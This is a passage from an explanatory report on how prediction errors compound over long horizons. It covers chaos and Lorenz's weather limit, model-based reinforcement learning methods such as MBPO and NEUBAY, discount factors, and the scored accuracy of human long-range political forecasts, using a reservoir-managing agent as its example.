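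MoSim was also accurate only at short range. When Li and colleagues lengthened the rollouts on three representative tasks, its error grew exponentially. They attribute this to MoSim predicting each state from the previous one alone, which leaves it little chance to correct drift. The errors of the other three models depended less on distance, possibly because these models lose the details early and then rely on general patterns of how objects move. On the spin task, errors even fell at longer range, probably because the object eventually stops and becomes easy to predict. A small one-step error is therefore a poor guide to the error 90 steps later.

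Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, tested the bound more directly. Their world models represent networks whose nodes might be software agents or tools, with links between those that affect each other. They used seven network shapes with 50 nodes, from a chain to a complete network, where every node links to every other, with three random seeds for each shape. They estimated L by multiplying two measures, how widely the network spreads a disturbance and how much the model's learned weights enlarge it. The estimates ranged from 8.7 for the chain to 225 for the complete network.

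Even L = 8.7 would allow an error to grow about 10³⁰-fold in 32 steps. But the median squared error after 32 steps was between 0.0002 and 0.0005, and it had barely changed since step 4. The simulator itself adds random noise with a variance of 0.0001 at every step, so the error could not have been much lower. Some rollouts did diverge, though the medians don't reflect this. It happened for all three seeds on scale-free networks, where a few nodes have very many links, and for one seed in three on two other shapes. The complete network had by far the highest estimated L, yet none of its rollouts diverged. In these tests the bound was little help in predicting typical errors or which networks would have rollouts that diverged.

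Song and Cai's analysis identifies a danger that a single value of L can miss. When a model predicts both the nodes and the links, an error in one can cause an error in the other. Suppose each kind of error would shrink to 0.9 of its size per step on its own, but also passes 0.2 of its size to the other kind. Under their formula, the combined error then grows by a factor of 1.1 per step. A river basin model that predicts both water levels and dam operators' decisions could have this problem, even if each half looks stable when engineers test it separately.

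### Chaos and the value of better measurements

A better world model can reduce ε, but in some systems nearby states really do move apart, and an accurate model has to reproduce that. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially on average, even though the system as a whole stays within limits. A difference of δ₀ between two initial states becomes, after a time t, roughly

δ(t) ≈ δ₀·e^(λt)

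where λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*, the average rate at which tiny differences grow. A system has several such exponents, one for each independent direction in which two states can differ, and the largest soon dominates. If it is positive, the doubling time is ln 2/λ. Errors that double every two days correspond to λ = 0.35 per day, or a daily L of about 1.41.

A forecast is useful until its error reaches some tolerable size Δ, which happens after

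T ≈ (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ₀)

Better measurements extend the forecast only a little, because its range grows with the logarithm of their accuracy. If the error doubles every two days, a 1% error reaches 100% after 6.6 doublings, or about 13 days. Measuring the initial state 100 times more accurately gains the agent another 13 days. Gaining 13 more requires another hundredfold improvement, so tripling the original range takes 10,000 times the original accuracy. This limit applies even to an agent with a perfect world model, because no instrument measures the present exactly.

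If errors grow exponentially, an agent could in principle forecast as far ahead as it liked by measuring precisely enough. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this is impossible for the atmosphere.

### The two-week weather limit

The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, from gusts to weather systems thousands of kilometres across. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* summarises Lorenz's theory that errors double faster at smaller scales and spread from there to larger ones, so the range of prediction is finite. Suppose errors take five days to spread from systems half the size of the largest to the largest, two and a half days from quarter-size systems to half-size ones, and so on, with the time halving at each smaller scale. The total, 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + …, stays below 10 days however small the scale where the error began, so measuring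 ever smaller eddies extends the forecast by less and less.

Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, roughly estimated how fast forecast errors grow in the real atmosphere. Errors at the smallest scales reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, they have caused larger-scale errors of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind. These larger-scale errors then double about every three days. Lorenz concluded that day-to-day weather cannot be forecast more than a few weeks ahead.

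The two-week figure had a less solid basis than its fame suggests. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report that extrapolated from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. They add that Lorenz's 1969 model left out processes that matter for real weather, as Lorenz later acknowledged. In more recent simulations with detailed physics, errors levelled off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

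Vonich and Hakim then challenged the limit with GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps. They took 732 starting times in 2020 and repeatedly adjusted each initial state to make the forecast fit the weather that had actually followed. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, yet they reduced the forecast error at ten days by 86% on average. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted the forecasts to 32 days of weather. Those forecasts remained practically useful for 27.5 days and had some detectable skill for 33 days.

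This shows that good initial states for GraphCast exist, but no forecaster could have found them at the time. Some of the adjustments seem to compensate for GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same initial states to another network, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly, in which case the atmosphere would be more predictable than Lorenz thought.

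Another possible explanation is that such networks leave out the mechanism behind Lorenz's limit. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) note that AI weather models behave chaotically, with errors growing exponentially, but lack the extra-fast growth of very small errors that Lorenz predicted. They attribute this to the training data, which omit small and fast motions. A network can learn the average effect of these motions on the large-scale weather without learning how they magnify errors.

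They tested this on a standard toy model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, learned a system whose Lyapunov exponent (the rate at which small errors grow) was about eight times too small. Its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times more accurate than those of a network given the full data. They also compared four official versions of Pangu-Weather. As the time step shrank from 24 hours to one, small errors began to grow rapidly and the useful forecast range fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. The one-hour version also reuses its own output 24 times as often, which could account for some of the loss. But in the toy model, short steps had little effect on error growth when the fast variables were missing from the data, so the number of steps is probably not the main cause.

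*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four newer AI models that produce ensembles, sets of forecasts whose spread indicates uncertainty. In all four, differences between forecasts moved to larger scales over time, as they should. Only one model, NeuralGCM-ENS, began with small-scale differences well below their natural maximum, and these failed to grow quickly. This is modest evidence because the test used a single starting date, but it is consistent with the explanation based on training data.

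The two-week limit is therefore less certain than textbooks once implied, but the AI results don't refute it, because a network trained without small-scale data can't show that small-scale errors are harmless. The reservoir agent's practical limit is shorter, at about nine days for a forecast of a particular storm if Pangu-Weather's best version is typical.

### Why averages can stay predictable for longer

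A forecaster who can't tell whether it will rain on a certain day next March may still know that March will be wetter than August. Lorenz defined weather as the complete state of the atmosphere at one moment and climate as the statistics of many such states over a long period. If a modeller runs two simulations from slightly different initial states, their weather will differ on almost every day after a few weeks. Their average rainfall and number of storms per decade will still be similar, because these depend much more on sunlight, oceans and mountains than on the initial state.

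Lorenz distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. The first predicts how climate statistics will change over time, for instance whether next winter will be colder than normal, and relies on things that change slowly, such as sea surface temperature. The second predicts how the statistics would differ under other conditions, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air. Modern climate projections are mostly of the second kind. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) explains that these projections estimate how statistics respond to changes in greenhouse gases, aerosols or land use, and do not predict the weather on a given day decades ahead.

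Forecasts between two and six weeks ahead are difficult because the initial state of the atmosphere has lost most of its influence by then, and the slow changes are not yet a strong guide. Beucler and colleagues describe a benchmark in which AI models built for weather often did worse after about 10 days than predicting the long-run average for the time of year. An agent with such a model would do better to switch to the average at that point.

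Silting shows why averages help. Suppose the sediment that reaches the reservoir in a year typically varies by 50% around its average, independently from year to year. The 50-year total then typically varies by only about 7% (50%/√50), so the agent can plan for that total without knowing which storms will bring the silt. But averaging removes only errors that cancel. If the agent's model overstates the sediment by 10% every year, its forecast of the 50-year total is also 10% too high. And if farmers clear the forest upstream, the historical average no longer applies.

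Averages are also predictable only so far ahead. Lorenz thought that annual averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages 20 years ahead but not a hundred. A model that forecasts weather well doesn't necessarily simulate climate well. Beucler and colleagues report on AIMIP, a comparison in which AI models simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024 using historical sea temperatures. Several reproduced its main features, but some showed too little warming. Their results also diverged when researchers changed the sea temperature by the same amount everywhere, a situation outside the training data. This matters to any agent whose actions change the conditions, since it can't predict the effects of its intervention from past averages.

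### How model errors affect the expected return

The agent's score is an average too. An expected return covers many possible futures, so the agent needs the right probabilities and doesn't have to know which future will happen. The *simulation lemma*, a basic result in reinforcement learning, limits how far an imperfect world model can distort that average. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it for rewards between 0 and 1. In slightly simpler notation, for any fixed policy,

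error in expected return ≤ q/(1−γ) + γ·p/(1−γ)²

Here q is the largest error in a predicted reward, and p is the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is squared in the last term because moving to a wrong state can lose at most all the remaining reward, which is up to 1/(1−γ), and the agent has about 1/(1−γ) steps in which this can happen.

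Suppose a model gets the rewards right but, at each step, assigns 0.1% of the probability to the wrong next states. With γ = 0.9, the maximum return is 10 and the error is at most 0.09. With γ = 0.99, the maximum return is 100 and the error is at most 9.9. Making the effective horizon ten times longer therefore raises the possible error about 110 times, from 0.9% of the maximum return to 9.9%. This growth is serious but much slower than exponential.

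For very long horizons the lemma is too pessimistic. At γ = 0.9999 it allows an error of almost 100,000, although no return can exceed 10,000. Lobel and Parr found that the usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh 0.1% at every step until it has misplaced more than all the probability there is. They tracked the overlap between the true and predicted probabilities instead. After t steps this is at least (1−p)ᵗ, which shrinks towards zero but never goes below it. The resulting bound is

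error ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−q)/(1−γ(1−p))

or about 9,090 in this example. They also proved that no smaller bound holds in general, using a case that is easy to translate to the reservoir. The real dam earns 1 point a day forever, while the agent's model wrongly includes a 0.1% chance each day that the dam closes for good. Since the bound is exact, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from how the model learns, because better mathematics can't remove the gap.

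The lemma avoids exponential growth partly because it requires more of the model. Suppose the water level tomorrow will certainly be 60.0% and the model predicts 60.1% with certainty. This is an excellent forecast by ordinary standards, but the model has put all its probability on the wrong state, so p = 1 and the lemma guarantees almost nothing. Such a strict requirement is justified in a chaotic system, where a small difference in the state can lead to a completely different future. The lemma is most useful when the outcomes are random or the states are coarse, so that the true and predicted probabilities overlap.

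Song and Cai instead measured error as a distance between states, and their result again includes exponential growth. The possible loss from planning with a faulty model grows faster than linearly with the horizon if the discount factor γ times the growth factor of the error exceeds 1. If errors grow by a factor of 1.1 per step, discounting outweighs that growth only when γ is below about 0.91, which corresponds to an effective horizon of 11 steps.

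An agent that also uses its model to choose a policy can be misled in the same way as a tree search with a biased model. Lobel and Parr show that the resulting loss is at most twice the bound for a fixed policy, but their guarantee requires the model to be accurate in every state, including states the agent has never visited. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a bound that measures the model's error only on its training data and adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. For example, a dam model trained on years of cautious releases may be badly wrong about what happens when the gates are fully open. This bound also grows with the square of the effective horizon, which the survey gives as the reason some researchers run their learned models for fewer than 10 steps at a time.

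## Ways of keeping forecasts within their reliable range

Small errors can compound, so an agent needs to avoid relying on forecasts that have gone wrong. It can keep its rollouts short, check where its world model lacks data, plan again after every observation, or learn long-run totals without simulating the steps in between. All of these methods have drawbacks, and researchers disagree about how short rollouts need to be.

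### Short rollouts from real situations

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which starts short simulations, or rollouts, from many different situations that really occurred. The agent acts in the real environment, stores what happens and trains a world model on the stored data. It then picks stored states at random, simulates k steps from each under its current policy, and uses the results to improve that policy. A reservoir agent with ten years of records could start one five-day rollout in a wet March and another at the end of a drought. If it only simulated the next five days from today, it would get no practice at handling a drought. Varied starting points would let it practise for every season without simulating a whole year, and a value function would estimate the reward from everything after the fifth day.

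Janner and colleagues tried to work out the best rollout length, k, from a bound on the gap between simulated and real returns. In this bound, ε_π measures how far the current policy's choices differ from those of the policy that collected the data, and ε_m is the share of probability the model assigns wrongly at each step when the agent follows the current policy. Apart from a constant factor, lengthening a rollout from k steps to k + 1 adds ε_m to the bound and removes γᵏ·ε_π, because more of the simulated experience reflects the current policy. With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m = 0.08, lengthening the rollout is worthwhile up to about 22 steps. If ε_m is larger than ε_π, the agent shouldn't use the model at all.

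The original version of the bound was derived without measuring the model's error under the new policy, so it used the worst case, ε_m + 2ε_π. Under that assumption, the best k was always zero. Using a model was justified only after testing how accurate it was under policies it had not seen in training.

On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic, a leading method without a world model, did after 3 million. On a one-legged hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than shorter ones, even though the model was accurate enough to produce them, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still teaches the method in 2026, adding that the agent often learns from 5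 to 20 times as much simulated data as real data but needs the real data to avoid adapting to the model's mistakes.

Using a single rollout length for all situations is crude, because a model may predict ordinary days well but floods badly. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that learns how much error accumulates around each state and uses that to set its planning horizon there. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts MBPO's rollouts to where the model seems trustworthy. Both need an estimate of the model's error in situations where nobody has checked its predictions.

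### Ensembles and pessimism

A neural network will predict the result of release 10 even if the operators have never fully opened the gates. An *ensemble* can show that this prediction is a guess. The engineer trains several models on the same records, giving each one different random starting weights and often a different random sample of the data. The models' predictions are nearly the same where records are plentiful but tend to differ where there are none. For release 5, they might all predict a water level between 59% and 61%, while for release 10 their predictions might range from 20% to 45%. The standard deviation of the predictions is a simple measure of disagreement.

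Disagreement between the models indicates missing knowledge, which more data could supply. Ordinary randomness doesn't have to cause disagreement. If rain tomorrow is a matter of chance, every model can give it a 50% probability, and more data won't change that. The models can also all give the same wrong answer, because they share the same records and usually the same design.

An agent can use disagreement to decide when to end a rollout, or it can subtract a penalty from each predicted reward:

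penalized reward = predicted reward − λ·U(s,a)

U(s,a) is the disagreement about action a in state s, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The penalty makes a planner less likely to pick actions that look good only because its model is wrong.

Such pessimism is common in *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) compare two early methods in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. MOPO subtracts a moderate penalty and limits rollouts to between one and five steps. MOReL treats any step with too much disagreement as a permanent disaster, so the agent never relies on a value estimate for unfamiliar states. MOReL can therefore use rollouts of up to 500 steps despite severe compounding error.

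Pessimism can also prevent an agent from finding something better. Ni and colleagues give the example of a slot machine with two levers. In the records, one lever pays out half the time, and nobody has ever pulled the other. Their ensemble's predictions differed about ten times as much for the unknown lever, so an agent with a large enough penalty for this disagreement always pulls the known one, even if the other would pay out every time. An agent without the penalty tries the unknown lever a few times and then keeps to the better of the two, losing a little reward if the unknown lever is worse.

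A pessimistic reservoir agent might similarly never flush out silt because its records contain no flushing. That could still be the right choice, since a failed experiment with a dam does much more harm than a few wasted pulls of a lever. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty when safety is critical.

### Replanning after every observation

The reservoir agent that planned three days ahead carried out only the first day's release before planning again, a method called *model predictive control*. Each plan starts from a new measurement, so prediction errors can build up only within a single plan.

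The agent has to do this planning before every action, whereas a trained policy gives an answer almost immediately. Janner and colleagues compared MBPO with PETS, which plans directly with an ensemble in this way. PETS had trouble with robots that had many joints, such as the four-legged one, while MBPO learned to move them. Replanning also can't undo an action. If the agent empties the reservoir because of a storm warning and learns the next morning that the warning was false, the water will already be gone.

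### Learning the long-run total directly

An agent can also estimate long-run results without simulating them. In *temporal-difference learning*, it adjusts its value function after every real step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α·[ r + γ·V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here s is the state the agent was in, r the reward it received, s′ the state it reached, and α the size of the adjustment. Suppose the agent values a water level of 60% at 80 points. It earns 1 point today and reaches a level it values at 90. With γ = 0.99, this suggests that the first level was worth 1 + 0.99 × 90 = 90.1 points. With α = 0.1, the agent raises its estimate from 80 to 81.01. After many such adjustments, the value function can reflect rewards a year away, even though the agent has never predicted the water level on any particular day.

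This avoids compounding error in a simulation but introduces another bias. The agent corrects one estimate using another (bootstrapping), so a mistake about a late state spreads to the states before it. Accurate information can also spread slowly. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses an idealized procedure in which each round of updates reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. Guaranteeing a 99% reduction takes about 460 rounds at γ = 0.99 and 4,600 at γ = 0.999. The agent can speed this up by adding up several recorded rewards before it uses a value estimate. The longer sums never slow this procedure down, assuming that nothing happens by chance.

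The bias is worse when the agent updates its value estimates on the assumption that it will next choose the action with the highest estimate. Some actions rank highest only because the agent overestimates them. An agent that can act in the world will try such an action, get less reward than it predicted, and lower its estimate. An offline agent can't test the action, so the error remains and also inflates its estimates for earlier states.

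A value function also gives only a total, for one policy and one discount factor, so the operators can't use it to predict when a flood is likely. If the records cover ten years, they contain no examples of the effects of 50 years of silting. Some newer models are a compromise between simulating every step and learning only a total. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) describes a model that directly predicts which states are likely n steps ahead under a given policy, for any n. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Any-step Dynamics Model Improves Future Predictions for Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also try to reduce accumulated error by not making every prediction depend on the one before it.

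### The case for long rollouts

NEUBAY, an offline agent that Ni and colleagues first circulated in December 2025, goes against the usual advice by using no pessimistic penalty and often simulating hundreds of steps.

NEUBAY has an ensemble of 100 world models. It uses one model, picked at random, for each whole rollout, so that the rollout follows one consistent version of how the world might work. The rollout starts from a real state and the history that led to it. It ends when the task is over or when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds its highest level in the real data. The policy has a memory, so the agent can work out during use which version of the world it is in, as in the slot machine example.

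The models also use *layer normalization*, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size. This limits how much the predicted state can change in one step, so over H steps it can move at most H times that limit. In a test on a simulated running robot, the predicted states stayed within limits with layer normalization but began to diverge after around 10 steps without it.

Ni and colleagues tested the agent on 33 datasets. Most involve simulated walking or running robots, and the rest involve a robotic arm and hand (Adroit) or a four-legged robot in a maze (AntMaze). The table compares NEUBAY's average scores with those of the best rival method. For Adroit and AntMaze, the comparison is with the best rival that uses a world model.

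| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and three of these gains were statistically significant. It did best with records of behaviour that was poor or fairly varied. With records of mediocre behaviour that varied little, it was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets. The researchers tuned two settings for each dataset by testing the agent in the true environment. This is common practice for such benchmarks, and they did it to compare NEUBAY fairly with methods tuned the same way, but an operator who can't experiment on the real dam couldn't tune the settings like this.

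The strongest evidence for long rollouts comes from a test of a stricter stopping rule, which ended rollouts when the models' disagreement reached the 90th percentile of its values on the real data. The average score on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the agent greatly overestimated its future rewards. Reducing the ensemble from 100 models to 5 lowered the score only to 65.9. A small penalty made almost no difference on average, though the score on one hopping-robot dataset rose from 54.2 to 105.8.

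The reason for the collapse lies in how the agent estimates the value of an action. It adds up the simulated rewards for H steps and then uses its value estimate Q for everything later:

r̂₁ + γ·r̂₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹·r̂_H + γᴴ·Q

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the value function Q has a weight of 95% after a rollout of 5 steps, 53% after 64 and 8% after 256. A longer rollout therefore makes the agent rely more on its world model and less on Q.

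The two studies favor different rollout lengths because they differ in whether the model or the value estimate is less reliable. The agent of Janner and colleagues kept collecting real experience, which could correct an inflated value estimate, so it could safely rely on that estimate after a few steps. NEUBAY gets no such corrections and applies no penalty to lower its estimates. Janner and colleagues also used a fixed rollout length whether or not the situation was familiar to the model, while NEUBAY ends a rollout when its models disagree too much. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. The NEUBAY experiments show that this kind of agent needs long rollouts, but most of the competing methods combined short rollouts with pessimism, and the best of them still scored higher on average.

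Better models may extend the reliable range further. *ADM-V2* (Lin et al., 2026) reports the best results so far on both D4RL and NeoRL for rollouts that cover the whole task, where other models suffer from accumulated error. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a long rollout to find states that the agent's current policy would reach, then a short rollout from those states to estimate their value.

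These successes come from simulated robots, whose movements are far easier to predict than a storm. Layer normalization can keep a forecast water level within sensible limits, but it can't recover information about next month's weather that today's measurements don't contain.

### When planning less far works better

An agent with a poor model can sometimes get closer to a distant goal by planning less far ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) explained this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* by separating two discount factors. The evaluation factor, γ_eval, is part of the goal and determines how good a policy is. The guidance factor, γ, is a setting the agent uses for planning, and it can be lower than γ_eval.

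Let h_eval = 1/(1−γ_eval) and h = 1/(1−γ) be the corresponding effective horizons. Suppose the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and R_max, and estimates the rest of its model from n samples of every action in every state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the return it loses compared with the best policy is at most

R_max·(h_eval − h) + 2·R_max·h²·√( ln(2·|S|·|A|·|Π| / δ) / 2n )

Here |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions, and |Π| the number of policies that could be best at the chosen γ. The h_eval − h term is the harm from short-sighted planning, which shrinks as the agent plans further ahead. The h² term is the harm from model error, which grows as the agent plans further ahead and shrinks with more data.

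For example, suppose there are 10 states, 2 actions, rewards of at most 1, γ_eval = 0.99 and δ = 5%, and all 1,024 possible policies are counted. The bound is lowest at a horizon of about 3 steps with 1,000 samples per action and state, about 30 with 100,000 samples, and about 96 with a million, which is close to the true horizon of 100. The bound is very loose, allowing a loss of 85 points out of a possible 100 at the 30-step horizon. It therefore shows why an intermediate horizon can be best but is a poor way to calculate which one.

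The number of policies matters because of overfitting, in which a learner mistakes accidents in its data for real patterns. If γ = 0 and no two actions tie for the highest immediate reward, only one policy can be best, whatever the model predicts. As γ approaches 1, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies in the example could be best under some model. With more candidates, an error in the model is more likely to make a bad policy look best.

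Jiang and colleagues checked this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with 10 states, 2 actions and γ_eval = 0.99. With between 5 and 50 short records of experience, the best guidance factor averaged no more than about 0.65, and it rose as the agent got more data. They found a similar pattern in a game where the agent had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of simulations per move. An intermediate search depth was always best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

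They also tried choosing γ by cross-validation, in which the agent plans with one part of its data and tests the plan on a model built from the rest. This performed nearly as well as the best fixed γ at every amount of data. It can still mislead when the test data are scarce, because short-sighted policies may look better than they are.

### A lower discount factor as regularization

Machine learning researchers use the word *regularization* for techniques that keep a learner from fitting its data too closely, often by penalizing extreme estimates. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that lowering the discount factor in basic temporal-difference learning has exactly this effect. An agent that learns with γ instead of γ_eval produces the same sequence of estimates as one that keeps γ_eval but adds the penalty

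λ·V(s)², where λ = (γ_eval − γ)/2γ

provided the second agent also multiplies its rewards by γ_eval/γ and its learning rate by γ/γ_eval. Lowering the factor from 0.99 to 0.9 corresponds to λ = 0.05, and lowering it to 0.8 to about 0.12. The penalty pulls large value estimates towards zero, so a few lucky experiences have less influence.

The penalty applies only to states in the data, and more strongly to those that appear often. Amit and colleagues therefore expected a lower discount factor to help less when the data covered the states unevenly, and their experiments on small random grids confirmed this. It helped most when data were scarce, covered the states evenly, and came from a process that moved slowly between parts of the grid. An ordinary penalty on the size of the learned parameters, with no change in the discount factor, worked about as well on the grids. With neural networks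 and simulated robots, each method was better on some tasks.

In the robot experiments, Amit and colleagues scored every policy by its total undiscounted reward. With 200,000 steps of experience, training with a discount factor (γ) of around 0.99 gave the highest totals, and with less experience, lower factors generally did better. Discounting during training could therefore improve an agent's score, even though the score counted late rewards in full.

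### Planning with a partial view

An agent that can't see the whole state may also have less reason to plan far ahead. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, studied this using the *Blackwell discount factor*, the value of the discount factor γ above which raising it no longer changes the best policy. They generated 10,000 random problems with 10 states each and hid information by making several states look the same. As the number of distinguishable states fell, the Blackwell factor tended to fall too. When all ten states looked the same, an agent that considered only the next reward did as well as any other.

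This makes sense because an agent that can't tell situations apart can't prepare for a particular one and then take advantage of it when it arrives. In these random problems, the agent also had no memory beyond its latest observation. A reservoir operator who keeps a log of inflows could often infer what a single reading doesn't show, so the best horizon for such an operator may be longer than these results imply.

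In another experiment, Lefebvre and Durand trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. With perfect sensors, the highest discount factor they tried, 0.98, worked best. With some sensor noise, a lower factor could do better. With a lot of noise, every agent failed.

Even an agent that sees everything may lose little by planning only a short way ahead. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari linked the loss under an accurate model to features of the problem. Lefebvre and Durand explain that this loss is small if actions barely affect which state comes next, or if all states are about equally good to be in. A reservoir has neither feature, because today's release changes tomorrow's water level, and a full reservoir before a drought is worth much more than an empty one.

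### What a shorter planning horizon leaves unchanged

These results support a shorter planning horizon as a tool, but they don't show that late outcomes matter less, which is a moral question. In the bound of Jiang and colleagues, collecting 100 times as much data makes the best planning horizon about 10 times longer, up to the true horizon. But collecting more rainfall records doesn't make a flood in ten years more important. The goal, expressed by γ_eval, stays the same, and the agent plans with a lower γ only because this serves that goal better.

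The tool can also remove information that the agent needs. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that learning only from segments of a fixed length can make the best policy indistinguishable from a worse one, even with unlimited data and no randomness. Suppose an engineer cuts the reservoir's records into seven-day pieces and rewards the agent only for electricity and water supply. The data then include the week of electricity lost to flushing but not the benefit decades later. More seven-day pieces won't fix this, so the engineer has to use longer records or give the agent credit at the end of each week for the storage capacity that remains.

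## How accurate long-range forecasts of world events have been

Evidence about long-range forecasts of world events is scarce because nobody can check a 25-year forecast of a war until 25 years have passed, whereas an engineer can check a robot's simulated walk against a real one within minutes. An agent that plans for decades still needs long-range forecasts. For example, how much a reservoir's capacity matters in 50 years depends partly on whether the town downstream is still there.

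### Human forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years

The most useful record of human forecasts comes from questions the psychologist Philip Tetlock added to a larger study of experts' short-range predictions. In 1988 and 1997, he also asked some people about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last forecast period ended in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues then scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

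The 1988 group had 13 people, four of them specialists in nuclear weapons. The 1997 group had 34, including 11 specialists in nuclear weapons and nine in borders and secession. Both groups gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare that it had nuclear weapons and back this up with a verifiable test. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether part of a country would break away or a border between countries would move. The researchers chose these topics because they change slowly, which gave forecasters a fair chance.

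The main measure was the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The table also shows the score for always forecasting the base rate, which is the share of events that did happen within that time. No forecaster could have known this share in advance.

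| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Errors grew the further ahead people forecast, about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Some of this growth occurs because more happens in 25 years than in five, which makes the base-rate forecast worse too. Compared with that forecast, the nuclear specialists' error was about 67% lower at 10 years and 50% lower at 25. For borders, the forecasters' advantage fell from about 36% to 12%.

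Specialists were clearly more accurate than other forecasters on nuclear weapons. They gave an average probability of 72% to the declarations that happened within 25 years, compared with 52% from the others, and they gave lower probabilities than the others did to declarations that never happened. Specialists did no better than the others on borders. One possible reason is that scientists understand what it takes to build a bomb better than anyone understands what makes a state break up.

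This is evidence of skill at forecasting 25 years ahead, but it is limited. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the result depends heavily on three countries. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and answered in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. A sceptic could also argue that the questions were easy and the period was calm.

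Forecasts are also hard to judge because we can check them against only one history. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10 years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. A single attack would have reversed the ranking, and the absence of one doesn't establish that 5% was closer to the true risk.

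Forecasting over long time spans also requires arithmetic that people find difficult. If an event has the same independent probability f every year, the probability that it happens at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. A risk of 1% a year becomes 63% over a century. Forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance of happening in the first five years generally raised their estimates for later periods by less than this formula implies.

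### Why older forecasts are hard to score

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked for more long-range records to help the foundation Open Philanthropy judge how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more when making grants. He learned little from past forecasts.

Many long-range forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 but did not define "reliable". Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. Researchers later found two sources of population data, but neither had figures for 2000.

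Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes it hard to judge whether they were overconfident. Someone who is right half the time is overconfident if they claimed 90% confidence, but not if they claimed 50%. Few studies compared the forecasts with a simple alternative, such as extending the existing trend, so it is hard to tell whether the questions were difficult. Forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate, because nobody had a firm plan to check their forecasts. When one method did better than another, Muehlhauser could seldom work out why from the studies.

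His last reason was that the foundation's questions might be too different from those in past studies. Its staff wrote them quickly, and many concerned events with no obvious base rate. Tetlock's data don't have most of the other problems, but they do have this one, because the questions that matter for a decision are often not the easiest to score.

### AI forecasters over weeks and months

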